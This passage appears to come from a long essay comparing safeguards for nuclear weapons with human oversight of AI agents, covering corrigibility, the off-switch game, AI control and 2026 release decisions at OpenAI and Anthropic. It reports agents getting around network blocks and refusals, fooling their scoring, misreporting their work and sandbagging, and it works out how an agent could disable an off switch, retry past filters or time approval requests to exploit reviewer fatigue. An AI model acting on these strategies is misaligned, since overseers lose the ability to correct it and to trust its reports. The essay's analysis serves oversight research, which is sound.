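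According to the same survey of earlier research, critiques written by AI have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the AI critics also report problems that don't exist, which raises f. A 2025 comparison of four oversight methods, set up as games, found that debate did best, but every method worked less well as the gap between supervisor and system grew. Carro and colleagues report that training models through debate reduced reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing the task, in a study by Kenton and colleagues (2026). They also report that debaters in another 2026 experiment learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

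*LLM Wardens* (2026) also proposes giving the user a separate model that monitors the conversation and is meant to narrow the gap between the user and a persuasive AI. Like a critic, it can help only if it detects problems that the user and the first AI both miss.

### Does oversight require comparable minds?

Some critics think that no review method will be enough if the gap between human and AI abilities grows wide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can follow the reasons a government gives, legislators can judge how an agency is performing, and courts can tell when an official has gone too far. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent system, whose limited role in government people could in principle revoke, against six requirements,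 including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct it. He finds that the system fails four of them however it is built, and that better institutions would not be enough to fix two of those failures.

He distinguishes an opaque system from an incomprehensible one. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its maker kept the workings secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings to judges about the program's limits when it allowed its use in sentencing in 2016. COMPAS was opaque, but anyone with access to its workings could have understood them. Overseers of an incomprehensible system would not understand it even if they could see everything inside it.

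His most important claim is that checks which normally fail separately would fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governors and decline to reappoint them. But all of these checks depend on overseers who can judge performance for themselves, and overseers could not judge an AI system that far surpassed them.

The argument has a weakness as a general proof, because Rost counts the gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the normal checks to work. It follows almost by definition that the checks fail when the gap is radical, so whether they fail for a particular system depends on whether it has reached that point. He anticipates a related objection, that he applies standards from democratic theory to a thing defined as beyond them, and replies that the same standards give varied results for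 existing institutions. That shows the standards are useful, but not where the gap becomes too wide.

The veto formula also shows that a veto does not strictly require comparable minds. It requires d to be sufficiently larger than f, and a much weaker checker can meet that condition when the question is easy to check or a good critic is available, as Gemini 3 Flash did with its puzzles. Rost's argument is strongest for decisions such as choosing a foreign policy or going to war, where nobody can say, even afterwards, what a right answer would have been.

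The claim about checks failing together still holds, and it applies to much less capable systems than the one he imagines. Suppose three officials can each veto a recommendation, and each catches 20% of the wrong ones. If they judge independently, together they catch about 49% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they all read the same AI's summary and miss the same mistakes, together they catch only 20%. Adding approvers does little unless at least one of them has another source of information, as Petrov did when he judged the alarm by what he knew about how a real attack would begin.

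People can also trust something they don't understand because of its record, as they do when choosing a surgeon. Rost regards this as the most promising basis for accepting an AI's authority, but warns that a very capable system might influence the measures that people use to judge it. The reviewer can also learn from a record only how often the system is wrong (p), not whether it is wrong this time, which they need to know to veto it. A record also takes a long time to build when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, someone has to see about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure, under the same conditions in which the system will work.

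The company with 30,000 agents can collect 3,000 checked refunds in a morning, and a reviewer can compare any one of them with the order. Neither the collected refunds nor the comparison helps with a policy that emerges from many small changes. The officers in the nuclear command post have no record of how their AI ranks a real attack, because there has never been one, so the quality of their veto depends on how well they can read the sensor data themselves.

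## Safeguards for passive weapons applied to goal-directed AI

The veto formula assumes that a machine's mistakes are independent of the person who checks them. A missile fits that assumption because it sits in its silo whoever is on duty. It is a passive instrument, meaning that it does nothing to bring about or prevent its own use. Passivity was the last of the enabling conditions, and the engineers who designed locks for nuclear weapons could take it for granted.

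A goal-directed system selects actions to bring about some outcome. A person who stops the system changes the outcome, so the system may select actions that make stopping it less likely. Weapon locks are not designed for that possibility.

### What a permissive action link guards against

Permissive action links grew out of a worry that allies might use American nuclear weapons without permission. Around 1960, American inspectors visited air bases in Europe where German or Turkish pilots sat on alert in aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. As the story goes, the sentry told the inspectors he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

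The locks that Kennedy ordered in 1962 were more reliable than the sentry. The earliest were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each hold half of the code. The newest known type takes a 12-digit code. Headquarters can assign different codes to different groups of weapons, and a training code lets crews practise without unlocking anything.

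Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon, where a thief cannot easily wire around it. In the more advanced types, tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it. If such a lock allowed ten guesses at a 12-digit code, a thief would have one chance in 100 billion of getting it right.

Separate devices guard against accidents. In a modern American warhead, electricity can reach the firing circuits only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a signal from the operator that is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the other closes when sensors detect the motion of a real flight. Engineers estimate that each switch would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one in a million. An accident in 1961 showed why engineers want more than one barrier.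 A bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed in North Carolina, and on one of them a single remaining safety device prevented a nuclear explosion.

Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has pieced together the public record on these locks, lists the threats they guard against as enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. All of these threats come from people. His list doesn't include the warhead itself, because a warhead can't guess codes or wait for an officer to make a mistake. Engineers can therefore test a lock against thieves and fires, and the results will still hold years later.

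The best-known story about these codes is Blair's report that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for the silo missiles to eight zeros, so that the locks would not slow down a launch. The Air Force later denied it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with "use control systems", a different kind of coded device that prevents a launch. If the story is true, the people in charge of the locks defeated them, without any action by the missiles.

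Permissive action links also depend on a nuclear weapon being useful while locked, since it can deter an enemy from its silo. War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. An AI agent is useful only once it has permission to act, so it normally operates in the condition that a weapon reaches only after a presidential order, when nuclear safeguards are weakest.

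### Wiener and Samuel on the purpose of a machine

Norbert Wiener saw a version of this problem two years before Kennedy ordered the locks. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses an IBM checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who wrote it.

Wiener pointed out that stopping a machine requires both a means of stopping it and the knowledge that it is time to do so. He compared an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, its operators lack that knowledge even when the off switch works perfectly. The remaining protection is to get the machine's aim right beforehand. Wiener wrote that people must therefore make certain that the purpose they give a machine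 is the one "which we really desire".

Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that learning machines might one day help to decide when to fire missiles. They could learn only from war games, so if the rules of the game were slightly wrong, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

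On this argument, people can tolerate an AI system with an imperfect purpose if they can interfere in time to correct the results. If they can't, a lock or an off switch gives them the means to interfere but not the knowledge they need to do so in time.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the journal Science that September. According to the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In the version quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Samuel disagrees with Wiener by name: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

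Burck's (1964) Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* reported that Samuel later allowed one apparent exception, in which someone might build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Samuel guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession", though he admitted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected.

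Samuel was right that a machine doesn't need a will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner put into it. Samuel's point about rules doesn't fit modern AI, because developers don't write the rules a model follows. They write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Samuel also told Burck that people would be able to control a mechanical brain better to the extent that they understood it better. If so, people who build systems they understand poorly should expect to control them poorly, which supports Wiener.

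### Why an agent might avoid the off switch

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if left running, but a 20% chance of being switched off first. It will then finish with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Disabling the off switch raises this to 90%, if doing so doesn't otherwise affect the task. A system that selects whatever action makes finishing most likely will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, made the same point with a joke that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats.

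An agent with reason to disable the switch also has reason to use any subtler method that makes a person less likely to say no. It could ask for approval late in a long session, when approval fatigue has set in. It could split an action into steps that each look harmless, or do the irreversible part before asking. Nobody would have to intend this. If training rewards finished tasks, and agents that ask at convenient moments finish more of them, training will strengthen the habit. Greenblatt found, when investigating the Hugging Face attack, that current AI agents sometimes work around limits people have set.

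Safeguards against random faults can also fail against a system that keeps trying. Suppose a filter blocks 999 out of every 1,000 ways of doing something forbidden. A random fault then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An agent that tries a new way after each refusal has a 63% chance of getting through within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. A fast agent could make 3,000 tries in an afternoon.

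The designers of nuclear locks kept thieves from guessing the code by limiting the number of wrong attempts. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit and turns to the user after at most twenty blocked actions in a session. With twenty tries, the agent's chance of getting through falls to about 2%. But if all 30,000 of the company's agents tried, about 600 would still succeed.

### What corrigibility demands

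Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown without resisting. Nate Soares and colleagues set out what it requires in *Corrigibility* (2015):

- The system tolerates its developers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs its safety measures if they break, or at least reports the damage.
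- It preserves its developers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A missile meets the first two requirements by doing nothing. Nobody expects a missile to report that someone has cut the wires on its lock, but under the third requirement an AI system must actively report tampering with its safeguards.

One way to make an AI system accept shutdown is to reward it for being switched off. If the reward is smaller than what the system would gain by carrying on, it has an incentive to resist. If the reward is larger, it has an incentive to misbehave so that somebody switches it off. Soares and his colleagues therefore looked for ways to make the two outcomes equal in value. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's team could do was to make the system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a system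 has no reason to fight its developers, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four approaches to the problem, each with an obvious difficulty.

| Approach | How it is meant to work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The system's score is the same whether or not people interfere | It has no reason to protect the switch |
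| Ignorance | The system cannot learn that people might stop it | An agent that reads the internet will probably find out |
| Suicidality | The system prefers to be off, and shuts itself down once it can do damage | It may shut down as soon as it is capable enough to be useful |
| Uncertainty | The system is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence | People's decisions have to be good evidence |

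### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the uncertainty approach as a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know whether a particular action would be good for her. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

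Suppose the robot's information gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Deferring to a human who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth more because the human blocks the action whenever it would be bad. If she instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e.

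Deferring to a human who errs: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| How often the human errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 2 |
| 10% of the time | 5 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50%, the same as tossing a coin | 1 | 2 |

If the human errs more than 40% of the time, the robot estimates that it would serve her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

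"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human is always right, deferring to the human is never worse for a robot than its other options. Deferring is strictly better when, given what the robot knows, the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain what the action is worth gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human ever errs.

The veto formula gives the same threshold. The chance of vetoing a wrong recommendation, d, is 1 − e, and the chance of vetoing a right one, f, is e. The machine is wrong 40% of the time and both losses are 10, so the veto helps if 0.4 × (1 − e) × 10 > 0.6 × e × 10, or e < 0.4. A robot of this kind therefore accepts a veto exactly when the veto reduces expected loss, by its own estimates of the stakes and the reviewer's error rate.

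This is reassuring if the estimates are good, but as with any veto, the more accurate the machine is, the more accurate its reviewer must be. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that is 99% sure an action is good should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 10 and the gain stays at 10, the same robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less than about 9% of the time.

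### Assumptions and criticisms of the game

The result assumes that the robot only aims to benefit the human and that the human knows what the action is worth to her. It also assumes that the robot describes its plan truthfully, that asking takes no time, and that there is only one decision to make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as a deliberate simplification and leave complications, such as a human who is unsure of the robot's plans, for later work.

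To model human error, "The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues argue that these assumptions are often unnatural, and their version allows the robot to hold any belief and the human to make any pattern of errors. For example, the human may be better at recognising good actions than bad ones, as real reviewers seem to be.

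Anthropic's approval rates for ordinary requests and for dangerous commands can stand in for such a reviewer. With those rates, deferring in the example is worth 0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10 = 2.36. With the rate for testers who had already answered 50 requests, it is worth 2.02, barely more than the 2 that the robot gets without deferring. These are rough estimates, but even a robot that is wrong four times in ten would gain almost nothing from deferring to a tired reviewer.

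Wängberg and colleagues also point out that the robot can come into conflict with the human even though its purpose is to benefit her. If the robot estimates that she is too irrational to judge what is good for her, it will not let her decide. A government that bought such a system might be surprised to have its own decisions overruled for the same reason.

Other criticisms concern what happens when the robot's estimates are wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error in the range of goals the robot considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if an error makes the robot 99.9% sure that a harmful action is good, and it estimates that its supervisor errs 5% of the time, it will go ahead without asking, even though this is exactly the situation for which the developers wanted an off switch.

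A related criticism is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can from people, it may still be uncertain about what they want, but asking them would no longer reduce that uncertainty, so it has no further reason to defer. On this view, uncertainty makes a system accept correction only while it is still learning.

The assumption that the human knows what the action is worth is the hardest one to defend for AI that does work its supervisors couldn't do themselves. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does. In its version of the game, an AI helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off, even when both follow the best possible joint strategy. That may be good for the person, since the AI might know something important that she can't see. But she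 can't tell whether the AI is overriding her for that reason or because of a fault.

The off-switch game shows that a system can accept correction because of its aim, which is more than earlier approaches achieved. It doesn't show how to train a system to have that aim, or how to check that a system has it. Until someone can do both, a company can't rely on the game as a safeguard the way it could rely on a lock.

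### AI systems that are only tools

One reply, a modern form of Samuel's position, is that most AI systems have no goals worth worrying about. This is true of many systems, such as a program that translates a letter or marks a shadow on an X-ray and then stops. Rules for passive instruments suit such systems reasonably well.

These systems are hard to identify because the same model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another. It helps to ask whether the system keeps acting when nobody is there, and whether it tries another route when something blocks it. Without people, a missile stays in its silo and a translation stays on the screen, but an agent with a list of tasks goes on working. A heating timer also acts while everyone is away, but it doesn't look for another way to heat the house if the boiler is broken. The agent that got into the Medicare portal found a way around a refusal.

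Companies also tend to turn AI tools into agents, as Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would outperform tools because they can act without waiting for a person and can choose what information to collect. A safety assessment that relies on a system being a tool should therefore lapse when someone lets the system send messages, spend money or run programs.

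### AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work led to modern AI, proposes building powerful systems that have no goals. Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to estimate what is true, whereas they train today's chatbots partly to imitate people and to produce answers that people like. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

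Under the proposal, the Scientist AI could guard an agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action would cause harm. Software would block the action if the probability was too high. The guard would have no task of its own to finish, so it would have no incentive to approve the agent's actions or to avoid being switched off.

If it worked, it would restore something like the passive weapon, at least for the guard. But it would be easy to turn an honest answering machine into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would be most likely to make a company profitable and carries out the answer. The safety of the combination would depend on the person who wrote the question, and Wiener's warning about purposes would apply to them. The guard would also have to recognise harm that comes from many small actions together, as in the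 refund example, which it would miss if it estimated the harm from each action separately.

The biggest obstacle is commercial, because companies want AI that does work for them rather than only answering questions. The proposal is therefore more plausible as a check on agents than as a replacement for them. But nobody has yet shown that a system built this way can match the abilities of the agents it would have to check.

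### Nuclear staff as the better precedent

The strongest reply is that nuclear command has always included people, who are goal-directed too. Half the entries on Bellovin's list are people on the American side. A general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, later said he had worried that Power was unstable and had the means to launch the force. Officers could ask for permission at a moment that suited them, describe a situation misleadingly or exceed their instructions, the same behaviors that make a goal-directed AI hard to control.

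The armed forces also used safeguards other than locks. American submarines carried their missiles for decades without permissive action links, partly because headquarters could not always reach them to send a code. A launch instead required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. The military also screened people before giving them nuclear duties and removed those who drank too much or became unstable. Only some of these safeguards would work for AI agents.

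| Rule for nuclear staff | What it relies on | Would it work for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew does not hold the unlock code | Nothing about the crew's motives | Yes, if passwords and payment authority stay outside the agent's reach |
| Two people must agree | They are unlikely to go wrong together | Badly, if both are copies of one model |
| Screening and removal | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Partly, because developers can run thousands of tests, but a system may behave differently when it detects one |
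| Punishment and conscience | Officers have careers, families and scruples | No known equivalent |

The second row matters most in practice because it is tempting to have one agent approve another's work. Two copies of the same model are likely to share its flaws, so the second adds little protection, just as extra officials add little if they all rely on one AI's summary. A second agent can also encourage the first to act. In the July attack on Hugging Face, an agent that had hesitated went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

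Rules of the first kind transfer best because they limit what an insider can do, whatever the insider's motives. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues took this approach to AI models in *AI Control* (2023), assuming that a capable model might be trying to sabotage the programs it wrote. They had a weaker, trusted model check its work, and people reviewed a small number of the most suspicious cases. The method's main advantage over the off-switch game is that nobody needs to know whether the capable model has bad aims.

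Developers can also test an AI agent in ways that no one could test General Power. They can copy the agent, put the copies through the same temptation thousands of times, and read what each one wrote while deciding.

The comparison still makes AI look safer than it is, for two reasons. First, nuclear staff had a strong personal reason not to start a nuclear war, which would probably have killed them and their families. Humans have that reason already, while an AI would have to be given it. Second, a rogue officer still needed a weapon that did nothing to help him launch it. Rules for insiders were combined with passive weapons and, in many cases, locks, so their record does not show how well they would have worked alone.

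The AI in the nuclear command post is close to a passive instrument as long as it only ranks objects, because nothing happens if the officers ignore it. The company's 30,000 agents keep working after everyone goes home and look for another way when something blocks them. The company should treat them as staff it can't fully trust and keep the passwords out of their reach.

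## AI decisions that can be taken like a launch decision

Before an AI agent can misuse a password, somebody has to give it one. Before that, a developer such as OpenAI has to decide to train the model the agent runs on, and then to release it. People make these decisions far less often than agents act, and they usually have weeks to make them. A rule that requires a human decision is therefore more likely to work for these choices than for the agents' own actions.

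### Training, release and connection

Three decisions look most like a launch order: starting a large training run, releasing a model, and connecting a model to weapons or to critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The table compares each with the enabling conditions of a nuclear launch.

| Enabling condition | Starting a large training run | Releasing a model | Connecting a model to weapons or infrastructure |
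|---|---|---|---|
| Few decisions | Probably a few a year at each developer | Perhaps one or two a month | Few, if each connection needs its own approval |
| Distinct | Yes, though a run contains many smaller choices | Yes, it has a date | Yes for a new system, less so when an update adds AI to an old one |
| Time | Weeks | Weeks | Months or years |
| Independent evidence | Little | Some, if outsiders test the model first | Some, because the operator can test it separately from the developer |
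| The person understands the question | Partly, since nobody knows beforehand what the model will be able to do | Partly, since tests miss things | Better, since the operator knows what a failure would damage |
| One person is answerable | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Nothing happens without approval | Only until the run starts | For customers, though the developer's staff may already use the model | Only until someone connects it |

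The biggest advantage over the nuclear case is time. A president might have seven minutes to decide on a launch. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had critical hacking abilities, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it announced that Astra was ready for release.

Releasing an AI model can also be easier to undo than launching a missile, which nobody can recall in flight. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. But publishing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is the AI decision closest to a launch, because anyone can then copy them and the company can't get them back.

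### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

Most of the year's decisions concerned reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. A training environment is a task together with its tools and scoring. The table draws mainly on the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The last row comes from a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

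| 2026 | Company | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | The model was learning to fool its scoring |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | It was producing environments faster than it could check them |
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and held its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking abilities |
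| August | Anthropic | Paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | An agent in training had got around a network block |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| By December | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks | Unrelated to any incident, according to the company |

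OpenAI's decision on how to classify Astra shows what evidence a developer collects. Its rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, require safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

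It also concluded that the safeguards were good enough to release Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI still limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The decision-makers therefore had a useful option between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

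OpenAI did not approve GPT-6.1 Astra for release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a human decision working as a safeguard. People had a well-defined question, evidence of a fault and time to consider it, and if they refused, customers would keep the older model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the company is still refining the underlying model, so the decision stopped only the release.

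### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have at each level of AI capability. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

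The change has some justification, because a careful developer that stops alone loses its influence over how the technology develops, while less careful ones carry on. But a promise to pause is needed only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is when rivals are close. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead has kept just the part of the promise that is easy to keep.

Anthropic did pause some of its training that August without the pledge. That counts in the company's favour, but each pause now depends on what its leaders think at the time.

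### Who could have refused

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions. This resembles the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, since in both cases those in charge hear advice but may overrule it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not commit the company to any particular safeguard.

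A president is easier to hold responsible than OpenAI's leaders. In announcing its August pause and Astra's release, the company used "we" throughout and didn't name anyone who made either decision, so the public would have to work out who "Leadership" was.

Nobody outside either company had to approve any of the decisions in the table. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a government review of advanced models before release, but PPC Land (2026) describes the review as voluntary. British and American government testers also examine OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian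 and European law, OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval under the Act before a release. By contrast, a drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until a regulator approves it.

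### What the White House accord would add

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, and that the accord is not legally enforceable. It asks each company for four layers of control:

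- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord limits the auditor to assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the clause printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It gives no outsider the job of judging whether a company should train or release a model. The auditor's role is like that of the congressional auditors who examined the American missile warning system in 1985. They could report that the system still produced false events, but they had no part in a launch.

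The board committee comes closest to having a veto, because it must make sure problems are fixed, but its members sit on the board of the company that wants to release the model. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor.

Embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access to a developer's internal systems, would be closer to the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

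Outside testers can find things that a company's own tests do not. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it never targeted off-limits systems in an in-house test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different simulation before the release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an attack it had no permission to make in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Some attacks planted malicious code in software that other people use. Astra sometimes carried on after reasoning that the action was out of bounds.

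Both tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute warned that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation, so neither result measures how Astra behaves with customers. The results also conflicted, as two sensors might disagree about a missile: one test made Astra look safer than Sol, and the other made it look less safe. The institute had no power to delay the release, and it published its result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI may not have known of the result on 1 September, and its announcement did not mention it.

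An early trial of outside access had a similar weakness. METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. They published their review on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training. Embedded evaluators would supply the independent evidence that a launch decision needs, but to be able to refuse as well, they would need a rule that training or release waits until they have checked the repairs.

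### Harm before the decision

In the nuclear case, nothing dangerous happens before the president decides, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still collecting the evidence needed to decide. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened during tests and did not result from a decision to release a model to customers.

OpenAI's framework left a gap because it required safeguards during development only for Critical models. Astra, the first model at that level, had no part in the July attack. OpenAI's monitoring focused on training and on models its staff were using, and did not cover every test. Anthropic made a similar mistake, and later wrote that it had missed evaluations in its security work, "third-party evaluations above all". Both companies guarded the steps that looked like decisions and gave less attention to the testing between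 those steps.

AI companies have since added decisions that work like a launch decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The default is therefore to wait, as it is with a missile. The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

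Stopping a run is a human decision too, and it can be slow. In September, OpenAI's monitor took no more than 15 minutes to flag the agent that had reached the internet. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. That removes a technical delay but can't shorten the time a person takes to decide.

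### Evidence that comes from AI systems

The people deciding also see much of the evidence only after AI systems have processed it. At OpenAI, one set of models examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and another reads the full record and decides whether a person needs to intervene, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

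This was a sensible way to search, because agents can try far more attacks than people can. But the result is much stronger evidence that the flaws they found exist than that there are no others. The agents might share a blind spot with the monitors, or might not have tried their hardest, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging among the risks the company wants to study.

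Adding people doesn't automatically solve this. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Those small decisions mattered, because when Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model attacked other companies' systems in simulations and tampered with its own scoring. An executive who approves a training run approves all of its environments after looking at almost none of them.

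Tests before release can also miss the problem. After break-ins by its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### The cost of waiting alone

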